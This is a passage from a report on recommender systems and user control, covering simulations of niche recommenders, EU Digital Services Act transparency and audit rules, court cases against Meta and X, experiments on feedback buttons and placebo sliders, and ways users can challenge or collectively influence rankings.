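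In a simulation, Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (*Decoupled Recommender Systems*, 2025) started with one recommender for everyone, then added a second that offered only Westerns. Fans of Westerns were much better off with the choice, and mainstream users were about as well off as before. The supplier of Westerns also gained, while the other suppliers lost some of their audience.

*Fairness for niche users and providers* (McKinnie, Buhayh and colleagues, 2025) simulates film recommendation for users of whom 1.47% have horror as their favourite genre. Each user has a satisfaction score, updated with every new list: two-thirds is the old score and one-third is how well the list matches their favourite genres. A user whose score falls below 0.2 may switch to another recommender. When a horror recommender was available, horror fans' average score rose from 0.25 to between 0.50 and 0.53, depending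 on what happened to their data when they moved. Other users' average stayed at about 0.42.

Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, ran a larger version with films, books and video games. Users with niche tastes gained in 35 of 36 scenarios, by up to 192%. Mainstream users lost in 29 of the 36, usually by a few per cent but in one case by 26%. Niche users generally did best when their data was not transferred to the new recommender. The researchers think that when data moves freely, the specialist recommender also learns from mainstream users who are just trying it out, which makes its model of niche users less accurate.

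These simulations are reasonable evidence that one model can't serve everybody. But every simulated user knows exactly how well a list suits them, an ability that Schleef found to be doubtful. The simulations also define a good list as one that matches a person's favourite genres, so a recommender that offers only horror will always satisfy simulated horror fans, though real ones may sometimes want a comedy. A more informative simulation would give users a poor sense of which recommender suits them, as Schleef's participants seemed to have, and measure how much of the gain remains.

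### Would a market of ranking models help?

In 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed such a market for "middleware", outside services that sit between a platform and its users. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes one of Fukuyama's examples, a filter from a group of universities that would vouch for the reliability of sources. A civil rights organisation or a newspaper could offer its own. Supporters hope middleware would give users a real choice and prevent any single company, or a government pressuring one, from deciding what everyone reads.

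However, most people keep the default. About three-quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were on X's default feed, and about three-quarters of MovieLens users never used the menu. *Recommended Selves* argues that such findings reflect the controls platforms have now, such as a "see fewer posts like this" button, and that people might be more interested in a real alternative. Bluesky partly tests this by offering tens of thousands of alternative feeds to people who joined a network that promotes "algorithmic choice", and evidence that people use them is still modest. But nobody has tried this on a platform as large as Facebook, with well-funded feeds from organisations that people already know.

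In many markets, a minority of careful buyers keeps quality up for the rest. That works less well for ranking models, because a platform could satisfy the people who switch by offering good alternatives and leave the default as it is. Whoever sets the default would still decide most of what most people see, so auditing the default would matter more than the number of alternatives.

With outside services, more companies would also handle people's data, and each would need money to run a ranking model for many users at once. If they paid for it with advertising, they would have some of the same reasons as the platforms to favour posts that keep people scrolling.

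The problem of comparing models looks easier to fix. MovieLens users had to compare films from memory, and Schleef's participants had to infer each model's purpose from ten rounds of lotteries. A menu could show two lists side by side, or show the posts that one model would add and remove, and it could state what each model favours. Schleef's participants might have chosen more wisely if the screen had said that one algorithm ranked lotteries partly by what they cost the platform, although on a real site someone outside the company would have to check that claim.

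## What controls do platforms offer, and do they work?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to say what their recommenders favour. The largest platforms must also pay outside auditors to check every year that they comply.

### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 covers online platforms that use recommender systems, except small companies. Article 38 adds a duty for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

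| Provision | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Article 27(1) | Set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommenders and any options users have to change or influence them |
| Article 27(2) | Explain which criteria matter most and why |
| Article 27(3) | Where there are several options, let users choose between them at any time, with a control they can easily reach from the part of the site where the ranking appears |
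| Article 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender that isn't based on profiling |

Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, argues that Article 38 also covers adverts, because platforms use recommenders to choose them. If so, people must also be able to turn off adverts based on profiling.

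Neither article mentions source countries, view counts or languages. A platform must disclose in its terms if popularity is one of the main things it ranks by, but it doesn't have to show how popular any particular post is. A list of the most-watched videos in a user's country would satisfy Article 38 because it needs no profile, although it would favour videos that are already popular. Under these two articles, users can therefore learn the general rules of a ranking but aren't guaranteed the metadata they would need to audit their own feed.

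The words "any options" in Article 27(1) are also ambiguous. They could require a platform to give users some way to change the main parameters, or only to describe whatever options it has.

Some governments outside the EU have gone further on particular points. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to let people turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags that describe them. A New York law passed in 2024 will require social media companies to get a parent's consent before showing a child a feed based on the child's own data.

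### Why auditors disagreed

The doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) compares the first audits of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Fabbri and Ludovico Boratto first published this analysis in 2025.

| | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | EY | KPMG | EY |
| Ranking signals disclosed | 442 | 170 | 12 broad groups |
| Controls disclosed | 55 | 22 | One for each group |
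| Article 27 | Passed | Failed on (1) and (3) | Passed |
| Article 38 | Passed | Failed | Passed |

Instagram and TikTok both disclosed about eight signals for every control, and their controls differed only slightly. Fabbri concludes that the auditors' verdicts depended mainly on how they interpreted the law.

KPMG interpreted "options" strictly, counting only tools that change the main parameters and go beyond ordinary use of the app, such as liking a video. It didn't count keyword filters, which only remove videos from the pool, or general settings such as language. It also excluded the non-personalised feed, which Article 38 already requires. EY judged similar controls sufficient. TikTok failed on Article 38 only because its Stories feature had no non-personalised option for part of the audit period.

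KPMG's interpretation makes more sense if the aim is to give people influence over a ranking. Blocking the word "casino" removes some videos, but the model still ranks the rest as before.

Fabbri also found gaps that the auditors had let pass. Instagram lists its signals in its explanations but doesn't disclose how much each one counts, though Article 27(2) arguably requires it to. Instagram had a setting for how much political content people see from accounts they don't follow, but left it out of the relevant explanation. TikTok responded to its failed audit by promising to finish assessing its processes and add controls "as appropriate", and repeated that sentence throughout its reply.

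Auditors can confirm that a control exists or test what it does. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found both approaches in the audits. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options. Meta's auditors confirmed that Facebook users could easily reach an option in the interface and select it. Only the before-and-after comparison could reveal a control that does nothing. The paper also criticises the audits for overlooking how people experience the controls.

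Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Fabbri cites legal scholars who warn that platforms could pick whichever firm sets the easiest tests, and that an auditor may want to keep the platform as a client for financial audits. Instagram's pass and TikTok's fail don't prove that this happened, but they show how much the choice of auditor could matter.

### The Dutch case against Meta

The first court to interpret Article 27(3) was stricter than Meta's auditors. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. It complained that the option was hard to find and didn't last. If someone picked the chronological feed, then closed the app or went to another section, the profiled feed came back.

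The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. The judges acted within about a week and a half because the Netherlands was holding a national election on 29 October. Fabbri notes that Article 27(3) doesn't explicitly require a choice to last. The court inferred that requirement from the article's purpose. It reasoned that nobody means to cancel their choice of feed by moving to another section of an app, and that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". It also held that the design broke Article 25, which bans manipulative interfaces.

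The court ordered Meta to remember people's choice and make the option easy to reach. The court's model was the comments sections of Meta's apps, where users could already switch between "For you" and "Latest" with one tap.

Meta argued that the order should lapse after the election and that it would need six to twelve months to make the changes. As Fabbri points out, if both arguments had been accepted, Meta would never have had to comply. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline, except for about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March. It had appealed, but the day before the hearing it dropped its objections to the substance of the ruling and contested only procedural points, mainly whether the case was urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

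A setting that resets itself matters because most people keep the default feed. Under Instagram's old design, someone who opened the app six times a day would have had to choose the chronological feed at least six times a day to avoid the default. A survey that asked whether she had ever used the option would have counted her as a user, even if she spent most of her time on the profiled feed.

The ruling protects only Dutch users, though other courts may follow it. Meta says the issue is one for the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms. According to Fabbri, the Commission hasn't officially interpreted Article 27(3). The Commission has opened proceedings over the design of Instagram and TikTok, including whether they draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar content. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting children ask platforms to prioritize what young users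 say they want, explain each recommendation, and let children choose the kinds of content they see. The guidelines aren't binding, but Fabbri thinks they may become the standard regulators use to judge compliance.

### What people can change

Most platform controls let people reject something after they have seen it. The list below covers the main controls that act on content and leaves out ordinary actions such as following an account.

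| Platform | To see less of something | To ask for something |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Mark posts "not interested", hide posts with chosen words, reduce political or sensitive content | Increase political or sensitive content, edit a list of topics |
| TikTok | Mark videos "Not Interested", filter keywords, restart the feed from scratch | Move sliders for more than ten topics |
| YouTube | "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", delete or pause watch history | Pick from topics that YouTube suggests |

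Platforms have been adding controls that let people choose which topics they see. TikTok added topic sliders, called "Manage Topics", in 2025. In December 2025 Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics it has inferred they like in Reels, its short-video section, and lets them add or remove topics. In early 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, added "Dear Algo", which adjusts a user's feed for three days after they write a public post asking to see more or less of something. This is easy to use, but because the post is public, few people would want to use it for sensitive topics such as dieting or divorce.

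Fabbri criticises several of the older controls. Instagram doesn't explain how choosing "less" political content affects each of its recommenders. Restarting a TikTok feed throws away the recommendations someone liked along with the ones they didn't. YouTube users can pick only from the topics it offers.

YouTube also has no single switch for turning off profiling. People have to turn off or delete their watch history, search history and other activity separately. YouTube's auditors accepted this as compliance with Article 38.

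### Does pressing "not interested" work?

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube a different signal depending on the volunteer's group, and in one group it sent nothing. Mozilla then measured the bad recommendation rate, meaning how often YouTube still recommended videos similar to the ones volunteers had rejected.

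| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective button prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. That is a fair reason not to remove everything similar to a rejected video, but "Not interested" prevented about one in nine unwanted recommendations, and people who press it probably expect more than that.

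The results are now four years old, so they may not describe YouTube today. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and got substantially different results. Small changes to how its simulated users behaved also changed the findings.

The most detailed recent test is of TikTok's phone app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 videos on that topic, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Of those 200 videos, 89 were about cooking in the cooking account, compared with 17 in an account that had skipped everything. The sports betting account was shown 89 videos on its topic, compared with 3, and the fitness account was shown 76, also compared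 with 3.

The researchers then copied an account by recording the data that the app had sent to TikTok about what the account watched and sending the same data from new accounts. The copies got similar recommendations to the original, so the researchers could treat each copy differently and attribute later differences to the treatment.

In a first test with cooking, two copies kept watching the videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested".

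| What the accounts did | Share of cooking videos in the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button reduced cooking videos to about the level seen on an account with no history. In 15 further runs across the three topics, it worked significantly better than skipping in 10 and about as well in the other 5. But people have to long-press a video or open the "Share" menu to find it, and many may not know it exists.

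Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts that had objected to a topic start watching it again after 200 videos, while others kept objecting. The topic came back strongly in 11 of 15 runs among accounts that had only skipped videos, including all five for cooking, and less often among accounts that had pressed the button.

TikTok could defend this, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them. It is harder to defend when someone who is trying to stop gambling watches one betting video in a weak moment. TikTok can't distinguish these two people by their viewing alone. A setting that stays on until the user turns it off would let the second person tell TikTok what she wants before she is tempted.

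The accounts were simpler than real people, who have many interests and don't watch every video on a topic to the end. The language model used to identify on-topic videos also missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so their true share was probably higher than reported.

### Sliders that do nothing

A placebo control is a setting that appears to change a ranking but doesn't. An experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people like such settings. Participants used a Twitter feed with a "popularity" slider that actually shuffled the posts at random, and the slider raised their satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

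Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested the placebo effect of control settings again with 762 people from a random sample of US households. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds, then rated how satisfied they were and how much control they felt they had.

| What people had | People | Used the control |
|---|---|---|
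| No control, newest posts first | 66 | |
| No control, posts in random order | 66 | |
| A slider that filtered posts by popularity | 254 | 32% |
| A slider that showed random posts | 226 | 28% |
| A button that swapped the first two threads | 150 | 29% |

Satisfaction was similar in all five groups. The largest gap, between people with the working slider and people with a random feed and no control, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Follow-up tests with 123 people using their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

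Most people never touched the controls, which helps explain the small gaps. Those who used a slider felt a little more in control and a little more satisfied, whether or not it worked. Using the placebo slider raised the chance of a high rating for control from about 8% to 12%. The estimated effect on feeling in control was slightly larger for the placebo slider than for the working one, but the ranges overlap so much that the effects could easily be equal.

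The other conditions tested different explanations for this. The swap button didn't make people more satisfied, as it should have if they simply enjoyed clicking, and neither did the random feed, as it should have if they enjoyed variety. People who had a slider but didn't use it weren't more satisfied either, so having a control on the screen wasn't enough. The best-fitting explanation was that people who move a slider expect a better feed, and this expectation shapes how they judge it.

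This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups because people chose whether to use the slider. The researchers adjusted for differences such as how much control people generally feel over their lives, but those who used the slider may have differed in other ways.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment found a larger effect because it showed people only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider gave them something new to read. In the newer experiment, people could keep scrolling.

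The small effect gives companies less reason to build fake controls. But people couldn't feel the difference between a slider that worked and one that didn't, even with immediate feedback, and on real platforms, buttons like "see less like this" may take days to have an effect. Companies therefore can't treat users' reported sense of control as evidence that their settings work.

### Feeling in control

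Many studies of user control measure only what people feel. *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) tested controls in software that recommends videos and articles to students. The study divided 184 people into four equal groups. Everyone could mark concepts they hadn't understood, which the system used to choose recommendations. Three groups also got one kind of extra control.

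| Extra control | What people could do | Average rating of perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only mark concepts | 3.13 |
| Input | Choose which concepts to use and how much each counts | 3.51 |
| Process | Change the algorithm and the weight of factors such as views and likes | 3.35 |
| Output | Sort, save and rate the recommendations | 2.96 |

The groups differed significantly only in how much control people felt they had, and on that measure only the input and output groups differed significantly from each other. The kind of control accounted for about 5% of the variation in that rating. Transparency, trust, satisfaction and the perceived quality of the recommendations hardly differed across groups.

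People who could only sort and save a finished list felt no more in control than people with no extra controls. This is similar to the complaint in Glasgow that filters came too late. One person in the sort-and-save group wanted to choose the concepts that the system searched for. But Ain and colleagues didn't measure whether the input group got better recommendations or learned more.

Ratings tend to rise much more when people compare a new prototype with the apps they already use. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), 19 people rated their sense of control at 2.77 out of 5 for existing recommenders and 4.51 for a prototype with more controls, and rated transparency at 2.95 and 4.63. No separate group rated a new interface without the extra controls, so some of the increase may reflect politeness or novelty.

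Fabbri and colleagues built a short-video app with many controls and ran two small studies. In the first, with 33 people, a pie chart of each person's topics with sliders beneath it gave the strongest sense of control. People also found it the most tiring control and most often named it as their least favourite. They used the controls less over time. Prompts to try them increased use for two rounds of videos, and then use declined again.

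In the second study, 13 of 20 people said the interface made them feel able to influence the recommendations directly. Only 9 said it helped them avoid unwanted videos, and 8 said it showed them more of what they wanted. But when Fabbri asked specifically about the topic percentages, 14 said these brought them more videos they liked, so people's answers about what they had seen depended on the question. The half of the participants whom a researcher guided gave more positive answers than the others, perhaps because they understood the controls better or wanted to please the researcher.

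### What happens when readers edit their profile

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured whether user controls changed people's political news feeds. It ran in late 2021 with 102 American voters, who each voted 30 articles up or down. Half could also edit a profile with two sliders for each of 11 topics, one for the political stance of the articles and one for how often the topic appeared.

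The system scored each article with a weighted average:

score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an upvote + 0.6 × match with the profile

This is the same kind of formula as the MovieLens popularity control, with the profile in place of popularity. The profile counted for more than the votes, so moving a slider could quickly change the list.

The website AllSides had rated the articles' political stance from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The researchers measured how extreme each person's feed was at the start and the end by averaging the absolute values of the top 200 articles' ratings. They divided people into thirds by how extreme their feeds were at the start.

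| Feed at the start | Change with sliders | Change with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle | −0.43 | about −0.12 |
| Most extreme | −0.40 | about −0.01 |

People used the sliders to move extreme feeds towards the centre, but some people with moderate feeds moved theirs away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a preferred amount of partisanship. A control that lets people follow their preferences will make some feeds more extreme, which is a problem if the control is meant to reduce extremism but not if it is meant to give people what they want.

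The less extreme feeds weren't more varied. Variety, measured from 0 (every article has the same political rating) to 1 (all five ratings are equally common), fell by about the same amount with sliders (0.17) as without (0.16).

| Articles in the feed | Extremeness | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| All very liberal | 2 | 0 |
| All centrist | 0 | 0 |
| An equal number of each rating | 1.2 | 1 |

Someone who moves every slider from the left to the centre swaps the first feed for the second, and sees fewer partisan articles but no wider range of opinion. To help people read more widely, a platform would need to show them the spread of political leanings in their articles as well as the average.

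Liu and colleagues report that the sliders made people more aware that their recommendations lacked variety. But this awareness didn't lead them to choose a more varied feed.

The differences between the two groups are tentative. Each third contained only 34 people, and none of the 16 comparisons between people with and without sliders met the stricter threshold the researchers set to account for running several tests on each measure. The experiment also took people to the slider page after every five articles, whereas on a real news site most people would probably never open it.

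### Getting an edit into the feed

An edited profile can change a feed only if every stage of the system uses it. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a way to add editable interests to an existing recommender. Its randomised tests indicate that fetching suitable items, ranking them and giving them a place in the feed all help deliver what people ask for. As with search filters, a ranking model can't promote items that the system never fetched.

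People also struggle to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed an interview that helps people think through gaps and awkward cases in their preferences before a language model builds them a feed on Bluesky. For example, someone who asks for "no politics" may still want to hear about a strike that will close her child's school. Participants significantly preferred feeds built from these interviews to feeds built from their own written descriptions. This is better evidence than ratings of how much control they felt, because they were judging the feeds themselves.

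Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built *PILOT*, another tool for making Bluesky feeds. It turns people's reactions to posts into explicit preferences that they can inspect. Ten people compared three versions with increasing numbers of controls. They used broad controls to set a direction, actions on individual posts to refine the results, and filters to remove things. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. People's experience depended more on whether they could check what a change had done and fix mistakes.

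## How can someone challenge a ranking?

When settings aren't enough, people have to complain to whoever runs the ranking. A photographer whose posts have stopped reaching people might want her audience back. A reader who searches for "famous surgeon" and gets mostly Europeans might want a different list, even though nobody has penalised him.

EU law gives people who read the results almost no way to challenge a ranking. It gives a photographer the right to an explanation, an appeal and an outside review, but only if the platform demoted her as a penalty.

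### The right to know about a demotion

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires services that host people's content to send them a statement of reasons when they restrict something because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Demoting a post counts as a restriction, as does removing it or suspending the account. The statement must cover:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
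- the facts behind the decision
- whether software found the content or made the decision
- the law or the term that the content allegedly broke
- how to appeal

The duty depends on why the platform demoted the post. If it wrongly classed the photographer's picture as pornography and pushed her post down people's feeds, it must send her a statement. It doesn't have to send one if its ranking model predicted that few people would like the picture, although she loses the same number of viewers. When she receives no statement, she can't tell whether the platform broke Article 17 or had nothing to report.

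Article 17 also fits search engines poorly, since they mostly list pages that other companies host.

### Mekić against X

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes what he believes was the first court ruling on hidden demotion under Article 17. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's automated system linked the post to child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name when people typed it and hid his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

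Mekić learned of the restriction from other users. He wrote to X and got a standard reply, then went to court without a lawyer through the European small claims procedure. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered the restriction but hadn't broken any rules, and that X had lifted the restriction.

X argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it covers restrictions on specific information, and X had restricted an entire account. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) disagreed, because reducing the visibility of an account also reduces the visibility of each post. X also argued that it couldn't reasonably send notices of restrictions, given the number of posts it handles. The court replied that large platforms have greater obligations under the Act.

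The court found that X had breached Article 17 but rejected both claims that Mekić had based on the breach. It refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully because he now knew the reasons and hadn't claimed any harm from the missing notice. It refused to order a proper statement because the case had already produced the explanation. He won on other grounds, and X had to refund $1.87 of his subscription and set up a way for him to contact it, or pay €100 a day up to €100,000. Leerssen calls the $1.87 the first damages under the Act, but the court awarded it for breach of contract.

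If other courts follow this reasoning, a platform can say nothing, explain itself once someone sues, and face no penalty for the missing notice.

Mekić's case was also unusually easy to prove. Leerssen points out that anyone can check whether an account has vanished from search by typing its name. A demotion in a recommended feed is much harder to show. If a post gets 4,000 views when the last one got 10,000, the platform may have demoted it, or the post may just be less interesting.

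Data protection law can help users obtain evidence. In a separate case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X on 14 April 2026 to give the restricted user extensive access to his personal data (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*, 2026). X had handed over only about 10% of it, citing company secrets, and now faces a fine of €4,000 for each day it fails to comply (MLex, *X must grant user access to his own data*, 2026). The order came two and a half years after the restriction. Leerssen also mentions a Belgian politician, Tom Vandendriessche, who won €27,279 from Meta over undisclosed visibility restrictions in a case under data protection rules on automated decisions.

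### Appeals and outside review

A user who does learn about a restriction can complain to the platform under Article 20, and the platform must review its decision. In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions this way and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. These figures cover removals and suspensions as well as demotions.

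Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Nine of these bodies now exist. Their decisions don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage with the bodies in good faith.

Users can take disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not X, to Appeals Centre Europe for free. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. The most recent figures, from its *Transparency Report* (2026), cover April 2025 to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions.

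| Outcome | Decisions | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Content reviewed, platform was right | 1,193 | 12% |
| Content reviewed, platform was wrong | 1,714 | 17% |
| No content from the platform, user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People are more likely to appeal against decisions that look wrong, so this isn't the error rate for moderation in general. In most of the cases that users "won", nobody outside the platform had seen the content.

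The figures also contain almost no information about ranking, because the centre began accepting disputes about demoted content only in March 2026, the last month they cover. People wanted an account restored in 44% of eligible disputes and someone else's content removed in 39%.

Winning a dispute doesn't always change what the platform does. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and under 7% against Meta. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system growing, but the Meta figures don't make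 it look effective.

Disputes about demotion will probably be harder to settle than disputes about removal. A reviewer can compare a deleted photo with the rule on nudity, but needs the platform's records to establish that a demotion happened at all. Appeals Centre Europe also takes 65 days on average to reach a decision. X's feed drops posts after a day or two, so lifting a demotion that late would not bring back the lost readers. It would help only with future posts, and only if the platform had restricted the whole account.

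Users can also complain to a national regulator. X argued that the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was exceeding its powers in how it handles user complaints, but lost in the High Court in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

### Rules for businesses

Different rules apply to hotels on booking sites and shops in Google's results. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and explain why they matter more than others. They must also disclose whether paying can improve a business's position. They don't have to reveal their algorithms, so a hotel can learn that cancellation rates count against it, but not why it ranked 40th on a given day.

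The law firm BDK Advokati writes in *P2B Regulation has teeth* that regulators made little use of the regulation for most of its existence, but it describes two recent cases. In November 2025, Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms, and Booking changed its terms by a French deadline in January 2026.

The European Commission now wants to repeal the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that repeal is complicated because the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful platforms, relies on the 2019 regulation to define services such as search engines.

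Member states prefer a partial repeal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) describes a June compromise text that would keep some of the articles and review them every three years. The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament has been slower. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a committee vote on a draft opinion for 10 November, and *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions inside Parliament's largest party group had paused negotiations. The ranking rules stay in force until both institutions agree on a text.

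The UK has gone further than the EU, though only for Google. The Competition and Markets Authority imposed a fair-ranking requirement on 17 June 2026, and Google has until 17 December to comply. The *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers unpaid results, including those in AI Overviews. Google must rank them by objective criteria and can't consider whether a website advertises with Google or has refused to let Google's AI features use its content. It must apply the same criteria to its own services as to competitors', except for up to six months while it tests a new feature.

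The notice also sets out how websites can object.

| Situation | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| It plans a change that websites could adapt to | Give 30 business days' notice |
| It plans another change that may shift rankings significantly and that it can explain | Give 15 business days' notice |
| At least 50 publishers send feedback within 30 business days of a change | Pass the details to the CMA within 15 business days |
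| It takes manual action against a site | Give a substantive response if the publisher asks it to reconsider |
| It manually excludes a site from its index | Offer an alternative way to settle the dispute |

"Publisher" means anyone who puts content on the web, including bloggers, but only manual actions lead to an individual answer. Suppose a software update pushes a bicycle shop from third place to thirtieth. The owner can send feedback, but she has to argue that the update harms a UK market in a way that doesn't reflect its purpose, and Google doesn't have to review her page. If 49 other publishers also object, the CMA finds out. This may be more useful than 50 separate appeals, since one update probably caused all 50 drops, but she still won't learn why her own shop fell.

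### What a reader can do

Readers can challenge a platform's decisions about individual posts. If someone reports a post as illegal and the platform leaves it up, they can use the same appeals as the person who posted it, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Appeals Centre Europe also takes disputes about posts that break a platform's own rules. Among the cases it reviewed, it sided with the user in 63% of those where someone wanted content removed and 52% of those where someone wanted their own post restored.

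None of this helps someone who objects to a list. A report button lets users flag a single post, usually for hate speech, nudity or fraud. A list of ten accurate biographies of European surgeons breaks no rule, and the platform has made no decision that a dispute body could overturn. A reader could complain that a platform hasn't explained its ranking or offered a feed without profiling, as Articles 27 and 38 require. A successful complaint would get the reader a better explanation or another option, but the default order would stay the same.

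Some projects help users collect evidence outside legal channels. Rezk and colleagues mention WeAudit, which guides people through documenting harms they see in AI image generators and produces reports for the developers. A version for search would have to save whole lists of results, since the problem is often a missing result. Like the Glasgow audit tool, it would depend on the company's willingness to read the reports.

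Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request publicly accessible data from the largest platforms and search engines and, after a regulator has vetted them, internal data for studying risks to society. Platforms have resisted, and in February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to share data on posts about Hungary's April election, including their reach and engagement, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026).

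A researcher who has figures for both reach and engagement can look for posts that people liked but the feed rarely showed. Members of the public who suspect a skewed feed can't request these data, so they have to persuade a researcher to investigate.

### Acting together

Users can also try to change a ranking by changing what the model learns from. Book fans on TikTok have organised to interact more with marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people who use platforms with recommenders and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

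Their paper models when this works. The recommender predicts the missing ratings in a table of users and items by finding patterns shared across the known ratings. There are too few ratings to learn every pattern, so it keeps the strong ones and drops the rest. If a minority's tastes form a weak pattern, the recommender shows its members whatever is popular.

Suppose 100 people rate a bestseller 1 and a niche novel 0, while nine people do the reverse. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, which here is the square root of the number of people who share it, so the bestseller's pattern has a strength of 10 and the niche novel's has a strength of 3. If the recommender drops patterns with a strength below 4, it learns nothing about the nine people's preferences. Now suppose 20 of the bestseller's fans agree to rate the niche novel 1 as well.

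| Rating the 20 fans give the niche novel | Strength of the weaker pattern | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | The nine get the bestseller |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | The nine still get the bestseller |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | The nine get the niche novel, and the 20 still get the bestseller |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | The nine get the niche novel, but so do the 20 |

The campaign's ratings must be high enough to affect the recommender's results, but not so high that the system treats the helpers as real fans. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a rating exists under certain conditions and give a method for finding it. The method requires the group to cooperate and share information, which would be difficult for a hashtag campaign.

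They also tested the method on data from Goodreads, a book review site. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books also added one of ten niche books and some earlier work by the same authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. The test shows that the method can work, but few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so it doesn't show that a typical campaign would succeed.

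Platforms may have little reason to stop these campaigns, which make recommendations more accurate and increase engagement. But bots and coordinated groups leaving bad reviews can exploit the same weakness, and defenses against them may also block the book fans.

Collective action can't change the rankings on the Glasgow search page, because neither BM25 nor MonoT5 learns from clicks. For example, an African surgeon's biography would keep the same rank however many people opened it.

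### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a teacher searches that page for "famous surgeon" and finds that eight of the ten results are European and none are African. She wants to make a complaint that the operator can't easily dismiss.

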